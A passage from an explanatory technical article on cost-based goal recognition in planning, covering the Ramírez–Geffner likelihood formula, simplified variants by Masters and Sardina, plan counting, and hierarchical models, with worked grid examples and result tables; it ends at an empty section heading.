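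Both methods also return at least one goal every time, because some goal always has the highest count. The observer therefore never gets the warning that an empty set would give.

### The 2009 experiments

Ramírez and Geffner compared the three methods on 2,447 recognition problems from four domains. *Block words* is the word-building domain. In *grid navigation*, the observer works out where an agent is going in a network of connected places. *IPC-grid+* adds locked places, whose keys the agent must fetch first. In *logistics*, the observer works out where packages are going.

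For each hidden goal, they took an optimal plan and drew three random samples of its actions at each of 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent. They also used the complete plan once. They measured how closely each approximation agreed with the exact set by dividing the number of goals the two sets shared by the number in at least one of them. If the exact set is {A, B, C} and the approximation returns {A, B, D}, the agreement is 2/4, or 50 per cent.

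The table gives averages for the smallest samples and for complete plans. Times are in seconds per recognition problem.

| Domain (average number of candidate goals) | Actions seen | Goals in exact set | Exact time | Modified FF: time | Modified FF: agreement | Relaxed plan: time | Relaxed plan: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block words (20.3) | 10% | 10.3 | 1,192 | 10.7 | 66% | 0.33 | 76% |
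| | 100% | 1.24 | 1,416 | 8.1 | 96% | 0.39 | 94% |
| Grid navigation (11.3) | 10% | 2.03 | 2,352 | 0.89 | 91% | 0.52 | 93% |
| | 100% | 1.03 | 1,915 | 1.15 | 100% | 0.63 | 100% |
| IPC-grid+ (6.5) | 10% | 2.01 | 125 | 0.65 | 95% | 0.10 | 94% |
| | 100% | 1.12 | 149 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.11 | 100% |
| Logistics (10.0) | 10% | 2.45 | 1,433 | 0.49 | 85% | 0.25 | 78% |
| | 100% | 1.00 | 1,179 | 0.70 | 90% | 0.32 | 96% |

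The exact method took about 20 minutes on a typical block-words problem with few observations, while the relaxed-plan method took a third of a second. In the other three domains, observing a tenth of the plan was usually enough to narrow the candidates to two or three. Block words is harder because many words share letters, so their plans are mostly the same.

Searching for a real plan sometimes gave worse results than using a relaxed one. In block words, the relaxed plan agreed better with the exact set at every sampling rate except 100 per cent. The modified FF did worst at the 30 per cent sampling rate, where its agreement was 59 per cent and the relaxed plan's was 74 per cent.

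The two methods also made different mistakes. With 10 per cent of the actions observed in block words, the modified FF kept 14.4 goals on average, while the exact set had 10.3. The relaxed plan kept only 7.8, so it discarded goals it should have kept. The agreement ratio counts both errors equally, but for most observers the second is worse, because a discarded goal may be the true one. The exact method could not discard the true goal here, since all the observations came from optimal plans. Ramírez and Geffner did not report how often the approximations did.

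The 2010 encoding allowed the use of unmodified planners, but it did not make exact costs faster to compute. With twenty candidate words, the recogniser has to solve forty planning problems, one matching and one non-matching for each word. In Ramírez and Geffner's tests that year, an optimal planner took 1,184 to 2,100 seconds to do this, depending on how much of the plan the observer saw. LAMA, a planner that can stop at the first plan it finds, took about 53 seconds.

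### How hard is the problem in general?

Planning in the STRIPS notation is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and it is as hard as any other problem that can be solved within that limit. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Goal recognition through plan costs is as hard as planning, in the sense that both are in the same complexity class. It is at least as hard because, with no observations, a goal is in the optimal goal set if the agent can reach it at all, so the recogniser must still decide whether a plan exists. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* proves that it is no harder by using the 2009 transformation, which turns the search for a matching plan into an ordinary planning problem of almost the same size.

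These results concern the worst case. Hoffmann and Nebel observe that in almost all the standard test domains, a planner can in principle find a plan in polynomial time if the plan need not be optimal. This does not help with the equal-cost test, which requires optimal plans.

The exception is a domain where every action has zero cost, such as a plan library translated into STRIPS. Every plan in such a domain is optimal, so a fast planner gives the exact answer. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* reports a test with plan libraries for simulated robot football, in which the planner FF took 0.2 seconds or less on average to decide whether a library could explain a sequence of actions.

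Later methods save time by avoiding planning. One family counts *landmarks*, which are facts or actions that occur in every plan for a goal. As *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* explains, the recogniser can extract an approximate set of landmarks for each goal in polynomial time before any observations arrive. It then only has to compare the observations with the stored landmarks.

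*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* still compares two costs but estimates each with a lower bound. It uses a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly, whose variables represent how many times each action occurs in a plan. The constraints include conditions that every plan for the goal must meet, and they require each observed action to occur at least as often as the observer saw it. Because the program only counts actions, it ignores their order.

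In tests on twelve domains with observations from optimal plans, this method took about 0.6 seconds per problem. Its agreement with the exact set averaged 71 per cent when the observer saw a tenth of the plan and 91 per cent with the whole plan.

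## How does an observer rank the goals that still fit the observations?

On the three-by-three grid, the agent's first move up leaves goals A, B and C in the optimal goal set. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method ranks them by giving every candidate goal a probability. A wasteful step then makes a goal less probable instead of ruling it out.

### From plan costs to probabilities

The method starts from Bayes' rule:

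P(G | O) = α P(O | G) P(G).

P(G) is the goal's prior probability. P(O | G), the *likelihood*, is the probability of observing O if the agent's goal is G. P(G | O) is the goal's *posterior* probability, and the constant α makes the posteriors add up to 1. The observer already has the priors, so it only needs the likelihoods.

Ramírez and Geffner derive them from two plan costs. Let c(G,O) be the least cost of reaching G with a plan that matches the observations, which is the c(G′) of the equal-cost test. Let c(G,¬O) be the least cost of reaching G with a plan that does not match. They assume that probability falls exponentially with cost, a pattern known as a Boltzmann distribution:

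P(O | G) = α′ exp(−β c(G,O))

P(¬O | G) = α′ exp(−β c(G,¬O)).

The positive constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. The agent's plan either matches or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one by the other removes α′, and a little algebra gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ = c(G,O) − c(G,¬O).

The likelihood is a logistic function of the cost difference Δ. It is 0.5 when Δ is 0, approaches 1 as Δ becomes more negative, and approaches 0 as Δ grows. The formula uses only the lowest-cost plan of each kind, so it ignores how many plans there are.

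With equal priors, every goal in the optimal goal set ranks above every goal outside it. If some optimal plan for G matches the observations, no plan for G has a lower cost, so Δ is zero or negative and the likelihood is at least 0.5. If no optimal plan matches, every matching plan has a higher cost than an optimal one, so Δ is positive and the likelihood is below 0.5.

Suppose the observer hears Alice's coffee grinder, and β is 1. Alice can't make coffee without grinding beans, so c(G,¬O) is infinite for coffee and the likelihood is 1. The plan for juice has a cost of 4 with the pointless grinding and 3 without it, so the likelihood is 0.27. If the priors are equal, the posterior for coffee is 0.79. If Alice has coffee six days out of seven, the posterior is 0.96.

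### Why compare with plans that do not match?

An observer cannot rank goals by the cost of the best matching plan alone, because this favours goals with low-cost optimal plans. After the first move up on the grid, c(G,O) is 4 for both A and D, although the move is a detour only for D.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with two plans for soup, costing 5 and 6, and one plan for stew, costing 8. If the observations match the stew plan and the soup plan that costs 6, a recogniser that picks the goal with the lowest-cost matching plan will choose soup. But a cook who wanted soup would have passed over the plan that costs 5, whereas a cook who wanted stew would have acted as expected. The example works for any costs in the same order.

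One way to rank the goals is by the difference c(G,O) − c(G), where c(G,O) is the cost of the best plan for G that matches the observations and c(G) is the cost of the best plan for G of any kind. Ramírez and Geffner considered this comparison and rejected it. In their example, an agent that can move only horizontally and vertically takes a step up. Goal M is straight above it, and goals L and R are further up on either side. All three goals have an optimal plan that begins with the step up, so c(G,O) equals c(G) for each goal and they tie.

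However, the step is better evidence for M. An agent heading for L or R could just as well have started with a sideways step, but an agent heading for M would then have needed two extra moves. Comparing with non-matching plans captures this, because Δ is −2 for M and 0 for the other two. With β = 1 and equal priors, the posterior is 0.47 for M and 0.27 each for L and R.

### The grid again

The four goals on the three-by-three grid work the same way. With β = 1 and equal priors, the move (0,0)→(0,1) gives:

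| Goal | c(G,O) | c(G,¬O) | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2,2) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B = (0,2) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| C = (1,2) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D = (2,0) | 2 + 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

B leads because it is straight ahead. When the observer also sees the later move (1,2)→(2,2), the figures become:

| Goal | c(G,O) | c(G,¬O) | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
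|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2,2) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| B = (0,2) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| C = (1,2) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| D = (2,0) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A's likelihood has not changed, but its posterior has risen because the likelihoods of the other goals have fallen. B's non-matching cost has dropped from 4 to 2 because a plan fails to match if it lacks any one of the observed moves, and going straight up lacks the second. C still has a probability of 0.18 because the agent might have overshot and be about to turn back, a possibility that the 2009 test excludes.

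The Noisy Walk example, on which the 2009 method failed, shows the effect of this tolerance. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid and has six possible destinations, A to F. Straight moves cost 1 and diagonal moves √2. After six steps, the best route to A costs 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2, if it includes those steps and 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1, if it doesn't. The difference is 3.2 for A and 0.8 for C. With β = 1, this gives likelihoods of 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C.

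In Ramírez and Geffner's plot of the posteriors, A, B and C lead until step 3, C and D lead after step 7, and E, where the agent ends up, leads alone after step 11. An observer who trusted the ranking would have prepared for the wrong destination for much of the walk, but E could still take the lead because it had never been ruled out.

### The 2010 tests

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains with equal priors. Three were versions of their 2009 domains. In the other three, the observer infers which attacks a hacker is attempting on which servers (*intrusion detection*), what a student is doing from their movements between places (*campus*), or whether someone is making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects they take and the appliances they use (*kitchen*). The hidden plans were suboptimal in campus and kitchen and optimal in the other four domains.

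The table gives the share of problems in which the hidden goal was among the most likely, and the *spread*, the average number of goals tied for most likely. The greedy planner is LAMA, stopped at the first plan it finds.

| Domain (candidate goals) | Actions seen | Optimal planner: hidden goal on top | Optimal planner: spread | Greedy planner: hidden goal on top | Greedy planner: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
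| Block words (20) | 10% | 100% | 6.00 | 0% | 1.67 |
| | 50% | 100% | 2.23 | 54% | 1.23 |
| Easy IPC-grid (7.5) | 10% | 75% | 1.38 | 75% | 1.38 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Intrusion detection (15) | 10% | 100% | 1.80 | 100% | 2.20 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Logistics (10) | 10% | 90% | 2.30 | 60% | 1.80 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.20 | 100% | 1.20 |
| Campus (2) | 10% | 93% | 1.33 | 67% | 1.27 |
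| | 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 80% | 1.13 |
| Kitchen (3) | 10% | 88% | 1.25 | 88% | 1.25 |
| | 50% | 100% | 1.33 | 100% | 1.27 |

With exact costs, the hidden goal always ranked first or tied for first once the observer had seen half the plan. After 30 per cent of the plan, this was already true in every domain except kitchen, where it happened in 93 per cent of cases. These success rates mean little without knowing how many goals tied for first. In block words, the right word was always in first place after the observer had seen a tenth of the plan, but it was tied with five others on average.

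When LAMA had four minutes per problem to improve its plans, it nearly matched the optimal planner. The greedy version, which stops at the first plan it finds, did well in some domains but badly in block words. There, it never ranked the hidden word top when 10 per cent of the plan was observed, and did so only 73 per cent of the time when the complete plan was observed. The ranking depends on differences of a few steps, and a planner's first plan can easily be wrong by that much.

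The samples were also small. The paper describes each row as an average over 15 problems, but no whole number out of 15 gives 75 or 88 per cent, so some rows probably use fewer problems.

### Why the true goal can rank second

In the easy IPC-grid domain, the hidden goal was not ranked first in a quarter of the problems when only 10 per cent of the actions were observed, even though the agent acted optimally and the planner computed exact costs. Ramírez and Geffner regard such results as reasonable, because a rival goal should rank higher if all of its optimal plans match the observations and only some of the true goal's do.

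The first move on the small grid is an example. If 100 agents head for A and 100 head for B, then under the model about 50 of the first group and 88 of the second will make the observed move up. An observer who sees that move and bets on B will be right about 64 per cent of the time. The observer will be wrong whenever the agent is one of the 50 heading for A, but no other bet would be right more often.

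The optimal goal set is guaranteed to include the true goal of an optimal agent. An observer who prepares only for the most likely goal gets a single answer but loses that guarantee.

### A simpler formula

The 2010 method needs two searches for each goal, one for a plan that matches the observations and one for a plan that doesn't. The second search is awkward for route planners. They can easily find a route that passes through given places or avoids all of them. But a route fails to match if it misses just one observed place or visits the places in a different order, and standard route planners cannot search for a route using that condition.

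Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), therefore went back to the comparison that Ramírez and Geffner had rejected:

Δ₁ = c(G,O) − c(G).

The observations here are places the agent has visited, and c(G) needs computing only once for each goal. Δ₁ equals Δ unless every optimal plan for G matches the observations, because if even one optimal plan does not match, it is also the lowest-cost non-matching plan, so c(G,¬O) = c(G). *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) extends this result to planning in general.

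On the small grid, the two formulas differ after the first move because B's only optimal plan matches that move. The simpler formula gives A, B and C 0.31 each and D 0.07, so B no longer leads as it does under the other formula. After both moves, every goal has at least one optimal plan that doesn't match, so the formulas agree exactly.

Using the simpler formula changes the odds between any two goals by at most a factor of two, whatever the value of β. The two formulas can differ only for a goal whose optimal plans all match the observations. For such a goal, the original formula gives a likelihood between 0.5 and 1, and the simpler one always gives 0.5.

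Masters and Sardina think the exceptional case is rare, and it never came up in their randomly generated problems on video game maps. They expect it to be even rarer in tasks other than navigation. Someone cooking pasta can fill the pan and open the packet in either order, so an observer who has seen both actions can always find an optimal plan with the order reversed.

This argument applies only when there are at least two observations. If the observer has seen only one action, and every plan for the goal requires it, there is no order to reverse. For example, when the observer has heard only Alice's grinder and the priors are equal, the simpler formula lowers the posterior for coffee from 0.79 to 0.65. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* calls the two formulations "effectively the same", which is fair when there are many observations but less so when there is only one.

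The exceptional case also occurs often on transport networks. In Masters and Sardina's example, a passenger boards the London Underground's Circle Line at Edgware Road and is next seen at Great Portland Street. King's Cross, Moorgate and Liverpool Street all lie further along the line. The simpler formula ranks them equally. The original ranks King's Cross first because going the other way round the loop would be the longest detour for a passenger travelling there. Masters and Sardina question whether this ranking is sensible.

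The disagreement may hardly matter in practice. If each stop costs 1 and β is 1, saving five stops gives a likelihood above 0.99, so stations that are all much quicker to reach in the observed direction would have nearly equal probabilities under the original formula too.

A more technical objection is that Masters and Sardina's implementation of the original formula returned no probabilities for a maze with only one route to the goal. Such a maze has no non-matching route, so Δ is minus infinity. The implementation failed because they wrote the likelihood as a fraction whose numerator and denominator both become infinite. Written as 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)), the likelihood is 1.

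Speed is the best argument for the simpler formula. In the 2019 tests on maps of connected rooms, the original formula took between 58 and 95 seconds per problem on average, and it exceeded the three-minute limit in five of the 18 test conditions. The simpler formula took between 3 and 7 seconds. Part of the gap arose because the search program was slow to find a non-matching route when one of equal cost existed.

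An observer who wants the original ranking can still avoid most of the computationally demanding searches. If c(G,O) is greater than c(G), then c(G,¬O) equals c(G) by the theorem, so only the goals in the optimal goal set need a search for a non-matching plan.

### Is the agent's current location enough?

Masters and Sardina then simplified the formula again. Let n be the place where the observer last saw the agent. The cheapest route that matches the observations consists of the cheapest route from the start through the observed places to n, followed by the cheapest route from n to the goal. The first part costs the same for every goal, so leaving it out does not change the ranking. What remains is

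Δ₂ = c(n,G) − c(G),

where c(n,G) is the least cost from n to G. The observer needs only the starting point and the current location.

Suppose the observer of the small grid knows only that the agent started at (0,0) and is now at (2,2). Δ₂ is −4 for A, −2 for C, and 0 for B and D, so the goals rank in the same order as after both observed moves, but with different probabilities. A has probability 0.34 instead of 0.76, C has 0.31, and B and D have 0.17 each.

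Every Δ₂ is exactly 4 lower than the corresponding Δ₁ because the route so far has a cost of 4, so adding 4 to each Δ₂ restores the original probabilities. Masters and Sardina attribute the flattening in their tests to a loss of numerical precision, and they reduced it by adding a large constant to every difference. The grid example shows that flattening would occur even with perfect arithmetic. The logistic curve levels off for large negative differences, so goals that should have very different likelihoods end up with similar ones.

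Because Δ₂ depends only on places, a security team that knows the entrances and gates of an airport can compute the ranking for every location in advance. It can also work out how close to a gate a traveller must be before that gate is certain to be the most likely. For gate g and one rival g′, the distance is

r = (c(g,g′) + c(g) − c(g′)) / 2,

and with several rivals the smallest value applies. If g lies on an optimal route to g′, then r is 0, since a traveller standing at g may still be on the way to g′.

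Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, recommend looking up costs in this way because calling a planner takes too long for most real-time uses. They add that there is no well-known method for storing the costs for all possible starts and goals in an arbitrary domain.

### What earlier observations are still worth

The result seems to imply that an agent's history is irrelevant. In an extreme case on the small grid, the agent walks up to B and back to the start, and the observer sees every move. Matching those moves adds 4 to the cost of every goal, so all three formulas give each goal a probability of 0.25, and even B, which the agent has already reached and left, is as likely as it was at the beginning.

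Most people would conclude something from that walk, perhaps that the agent is lost or no longer interested in B. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that their formula ranks the goals the same way whether a traveller zigzagged between many gates before approaching one or walked straight there. The 2010 formula has the same weakness.

Elsewhere the history affects the ranking itself. The cancellation works only if the last observation reveals everything that matters for the rest of the plan, and a location often does not. Masters and Sardina give three examples:

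- Someone loads a gun and later arrives at an airport, either to shoot an ambassador or to go on holiday. The arrival alone fits both goals equally well.
- A car sets off with 10 litres of petrol towards one of two places, which need 8 and 12 litres. The cheapest route through the observed points includes a petrol station for only one of them, so the cost so far is no longer the same for both goals.
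- In a kitchen with a single glass, someone drops the glass and then takes milk from the fridge, to drink either a glass of milk or a cup of tea. An observer who saw only the milk would not know that a glass of milk had become impossible.

In each case, the latest observation would be enough if it included the missing fact, such as the fuel level or the broken glass. Deciding in advance which facts to record is hard, and Masters and Sardina leave that problem for future work. In most tasks outside navigation, the observer is safer keeping the whole record and using the simpler formula, Δ₁.

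Even in navigation, some recognisers use part of the agent's history. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* starts from the single-location formula because its observer may see the other agent only occasionally. But it keeps a running total of cost differences that includes the number of steps between sightings, so a long detour between two sightings still counts.

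## Does it matter how many optimal plans a goal has?

The number of optimal plans does not affect the optimal goal set, but it should affect the probabilities. The cost-difference formula compares only the lowest-cost plan that matches the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, so a goal with one matching optimal plan out of a thousand gets the same likelihood as a goal with 999 out of a thousand.

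Ramírez and Geffner pointed this out themselves in 2010. They start from a sum over all plans π for the goal:

P(O | G) = Σ P(O | π) P(π | G).

P(π | G) is the probability that an agent with goal G follows plan π. P(O | π) is 1 if π matches the observations and 0 if it doesn't, so the likelihood is the total probability of the matching plans. Later work often keeps this definition. For example, *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) uses the same sum for actions with uncertain outcomes, but replaces plans with policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state.

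Ramírez and Geffner derive their formula from the sum in two steps. They assume that a plan's probability is proportional to exp(−β × cost), and then they keep only the largest term for the plans that match the observations and the largest term for the plans that don't. In their example, a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one matches, so the likelihood should be 1/4. The formula gives 1/2 because it compares the matching plan with only one of the other three.

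They call the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones, and when the best matching and non-matching plans are unique or differ in cost. On the three-by-three grid with β = 1, the first condition fails. Goal A has 6 plans of cost 4, 60 of cost 6 and 504 of cost 8, because an agent can wander or pass through A and come back. Two extra moves divide a plan's weight by about 7.4 but multiply the number of plans by more than eight, so the total weight of all plans for A is infinite. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) apply the same exponential rule to drivers' routes and warn that the sum can fail to converge.

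With β = 3, the six optimal plans have more than 97 per cent of the weight, so the sum is close to the share of optimal plans that match. But the formula gives 1/2 whenever only some optimal plans match, however large β is.

### One observed move, three answers

Suppose the observer of the grid sees only the move (0,1)→(0,2). This move is in one of A's six optimal plans, one of C's three, and B's only one. It is not in D's only optimal plan.

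If the agent is equally likely to follow any optimal plan, the likelihood is 1/6 for A and 1/3 for C. But the agent might instead choose each move with equal probability from those that keep it on an optimal plan. It must then choose up over right twice in a row to make the observed move, so the likelihood is 1/4 for both goals. The table gives the likelihoods, with the posteriors for equal priors in brackets.

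| Assumption | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-difference formula, β = 1 | 0.50 (0.26) | 0.88 (0.46) | 0.50 (0.26) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| Equal chance for each optimal plan | 0.17 (0.11) | 1 (0.67) | 0.33 (0.22) | 0 (0) |
| Equal chance for each optimal next step | 0.25 (0.17) | 1 (0.67) | 0.25 (0.17) | 0 (0) |

The differences grow with the size of the grid. On a ten-by-ten grid, suppose the goal is the opposite corner and the observer sees the last move up the left edge. Only one of the 48,620 shortest routes includes that move. The formula gives a likelihood of 1/2, while treating all optimal plans as equally likely gives 1/48,620, and treating the optimal moves at each step as equally likely gives 1/512.

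With equal priors, the formula never reverses the ranking from counting optimal plans. But it wrongly treats all goals with both matching and non-matching optimal plans as tied, and unequal priors can turn such a tie into a wrong ranking. If A's prior is one and a half times C's, the formula ranks A above C, whereas counting plans makes C more likely by four to three.

### How does an agent choose between equal plans?

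Counting a goal's optimal plans is useful only with an assumption about how the agent chooses among them. The domain model doesn't provide that assumption, because the plans all have the same cost.

Ziebart and colleagues argue that equally good routes should get equal probability. In their example, three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first stretch. A driver who decides at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. They object that these probabilities differ only because of where the road forks. A route's probability can also change on the return trip. On the small grid, an agent deciding step by step takes the route right-up-up to C with probability 1/2, but returns through the same cells with probability 1/4.

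They compared the two assumptions on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Each model learned from some of the trips how much drivers dislike different kinds of road and turn, then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips. The whole-route model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, against 77.3 per cent for the step-by-step model. The whole-route model also gave the real routes about three times as much probability on average. This is some evidence for treating routes as wholes, but few real routes tie exactly, so the result is weak evidence about how drivers break ties.

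People may also have a fixed preference among equally good plans. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who leaves home for either a grocery to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Going north first or east first takes the same time to reach the grocery, but this person always goes north first because that route passes through a park. If the person sets off east, the workplace is the better guess. A recogniser that knows only the travel times assigns both destinations the same probability.

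They learn the preference by training a policy for each candidate goal to imitate recorded trips to that goal. The recogniser then picks the goal whose policy comes closest to the observed actions. They tested this on a nine-by-nine grid with agents that always took a preferred shortest route. The imitating recognisers scored close to the maximum of 1 on F₁, a measure that penalises both missed goals and false alarms. A recogniser that had learned its policies from rewards scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

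The preferences in this test were artificial, and the method needs recordings for every candidate goal. Like a plan library, it can record habits, but it also requires some of the work of building a library. The usual test sets can't show which assumption suits real agents, because planning programs generated their plans. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* criticises this source of bias.

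### Do reorderings count as different plans?

Suppose Alice can also make instant coffee by taking the mug, adding powder and pouring water, in that order only. This costs 3, the same as ground coffee, which she can make in two orders. She now has three optimal plans for coffee. If each is equally likely, she grinds beans with probability 2/3. If the two orders for ground coffee count as one plan, the probability is 1/2.

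The gap grows quickly with the number of independent steps. If one recipe had ten steps that could come in any order and another had ten steps in a fixed order, the first would have more than three million plans and the second would have one. An observer who considered every plan equally likely would be practically certain that Alice was following the flexible recipe, even though few people choose a recipe because its steps can be reordered.

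Planning researchers have to settle the same question when they ask a planner for all the good plans. *Some Orders Are Important* (Katz, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found only two conventions in the literature: either every order makes a different plan, or two plans are the same if they use the same actions the same number of times. The paper lets users name the actions whose order matters. Two plans are then the same if they contain the same actions, with the named actions in the same order. For instance, a user with a delivery problem might not care which truck drives first. In one test problem, this method reduced 4 million optimal plans to 8.

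A recogniser may need to count plans differently for different purposes. If Alice's helper wants to know whether the mug is already on the table, the recogniser has to keep the two orders of making ground coffee separate when it matches the observations. It can still treat them as one way of making coffee when it assigns probabilities, and then divide the probability of that way between the two orders.

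The effect of merging also depends on how the domain defines actions. On the small grid, A's six optimal plans all use different sets of moves between cells, so none of them merge. If the only actions were "up" and "right", all six would merge into one.

Even after merging, zero-cost loops can produce infinitely many plans. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) discusses narrower definitions, including one that allows only plans without loops.

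### Counting plans without listing them

Optimal plans are easy to count on a map. The number of shortest routes to a cell is the sum of the numbers for the neighbouring cells one step closer to the start, so calculating the figure of 48,620 takes about a hundred additions. Ziebart and colleagues use a similar calculation on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. But a planning problem with 50 fluents can have more than 10¹⁵ states, too many to go through one at a time.

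Speck and colleagues developed a method for such problems. They set a limit on plan length and classify actions by whether they appear in the plans within it. An action is *brave* if at least one plan contains it, *cautious* if every plan does, and a *facet* if some plans contain it and others don't. If every action costs 1 and the limit is the length of the shortest plan, these plans are exactly the optimal ones. On the small grid, all twelve moves up or right are then facets for goal A. Goal B has no facets because it has only one optimal plan.

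They also define the share of plans that contain an action o:

share(o) = number of plans containing o / number of plans.

For goal A, 1/6 of the optimal plans contain the action (0,1)→(0,2). We can also ask about more complicated properties, such as whether a plan contains one action but not another, or performs a certain action at step three.

A related measure, the *significance* of an action, is the proportion of facets that disappear when a plan has to include that action. Requiring (0,0)→(0,1) reduces A's facets from twelve to seven, so its significance is 5/12. Requiring (0,1)→(0,2) leaves a single plan and no facets, so its significance is 1. An observer could use this measure to judge how much they would learn about the agent's plan from seeing a particular action.

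Some of these questions are harder than others, even when the limit on plan length is polynomial in the size of the problem:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does at least one plan contain the action? | NP-complete |
| Does every plan contain it? | coNP-complete |
| Do some plans contain it and others not? | NP-complete |
| How many plans are there? | #P-complete |
| Is the share of plans exactly p? | C₌P-complete |

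A problem is in NP if someone can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, and in coNP if someone can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is no. #P problems ask for the number of proofs that an NP problem's answer is yes, and C₌P problems ask whether two such numbers are equal. Most researchers believe counting is much harder than answering an NP question, which is why Speck and colleagues recommend facets when a rough answer will do.

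The tool Planalyst counts plans by translating the problem into a logical formula. The formula has a variable for each fluent and each action at each time step. Its constraints fix the initial state and the goal, allow at most one action per step, and ensure that each action has the right effects. A plan shorter than the length limit leaves its unused steps at the end, so every plan corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula.

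Another program then rewrites the formula into d-DNNF, a form made of nested "and"s and "or"s. The alternatives in each "or" exclude one another, so the tool can add their solution counts, and it can multiply the counts for the parts of each "and" because those parts share no variables. The rewriting can take a long time, but afterwards the tool can compute totals and shares quickly.

Planalyst's advantage over listing plans depends on how many plans there are. When plans could be no longer than the shortest one known, Planalyst finished slightly fewer test problems than the listing planner K*, 335 against 351. When they could be up to one and a half times that length, Planalyst finished 170 and K* 112. Planalyst counted up to 8.9 trillion plans for one problem in a domain where K* managed about 10 million at most. A recogniser that considers only optimal plans may therefore do just as well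 with listing, except when a goal has an enormous number of optimal plans.

### From counts to a likelihood

Speck and colleagues mention goal recognition only as a future application, but their shares would supply what the cost-difference formula leaves out. If the agent is equally likely to follow any optimal plan, then

P(O | G) = number of optimal plans for G that match O / number of optimal plans for G.

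For a single observed action, this is the share defined above. For several, the observer must also count only plans that contain them in the observed order. The observer could do this by adding the markers from Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 encoding and counting the plans that make the last marker true. The 2009 encoding would count some plans more than once, because if a plan contains an observed action twice, either occurrence can be the special copy that sets the marker, so one plan in the original domain becomes several in the new one.

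This construction is inferred from the two papers and does not appear in either. It assumes that every optimal plan is equally likely, and would give 1/6 for A and 1/3 for C on the grid.

Facets could reduce the amount of plan counting. If the observer has seen one action, the likelihood for a goal is 0 if none of its optimal plans contain the action and 1 if all of them do. Plans need to be counted only for goals where the action is a facet, meaning that it appears in some but not all of the optimal plans. In the grid example, those goals are A and C, which the formula wrongly ties at 1/2.

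### Choosing a method before an order

The coffee example suggests that people first choose a method and then the order of its steps. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013) built a recogniser on this idea in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, which first appeared in 1999. Their agent picks goals and methods from a plan library, then repeatedly carries out a *pending* action, meaning one whose earlier steps are complete. They treat all methods for a goal as equally likely, and all pending actions too, though an observer with better estimates of these probabilities could use them instead.

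In their example, an operator on a space station opens a panel and starts a generator, which fits a plan to increase either the power supply or the oxygen level. The oxygen plan has one more step, starting the oxygen generator. Each time the operator does something else while that step is pending, the oxygen explanation becomes less likely. This inference is possible because the model includes a probability for every choice.

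Zhang and colleagues combined this approach with planning in 2026. In their hierarchical model, a goal is a task such as making soup, and methods break tasks into smaller ones until only actions remain. The probability of the observations comes from three stages.

1. *Choosing the methods.* The probability of method m for a task is exp(−βc(m)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all methods for that task. The cost c(m) might be the number of subtasks.
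2. *Choosing the order.* At each step, the agent picks with equal probability among the actions it can perform next. If three are available, each has probability 1/3.
3. *Producing the observations.* The observer doesn't know how far the agent has got, so the model adds up the probability of the observations over every possible number of completed steps. Each completed action has a fixed chance of being seen.

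With this model, Alice is equally likely to make ground or instant coffee if the two methods cost the same, however many orders each allows. Each of the two orders for making ground coffee then has probability 1/4. The third stage also gives more weight to short plans because, if every stopping point is equally likely, the probability that an agent is at a particular point is 1/4 in a three-action plan and 1/10 in a nine-action plan.

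The exact likelihood is again a sum over all the ways of completing the task, which Zhang and colleagues can't compute for realistic problems. They use the approximation from 2010 instead, dividing the probability of the best plan that matches the observations by that of the best plan overall. This loses much of the benefit of modelling the order. Suppose the agent is equally likely to make ground or instant coffee, and each takes three steps before brewing, which can come in any order for ground coffee but only one order for instant. When a finished plan is fully observed, hearing the grinder should have a likelihood of 1/2. But each of the six orders for ground coffee has a probability of only 1/12, and the single plan for instant coffee has 1/2, so the approximation gives 1/6. It therefore understates the chance of a flexible method, which counting every order equally would exaggerate.

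Another compromise, which the paper acknowledges, is that the planner finds an optimal plan, which is not always the most probable one. A short plan that involves many choices can be less likely than a longer one that involves few.

### How well does the hierarchical model work?

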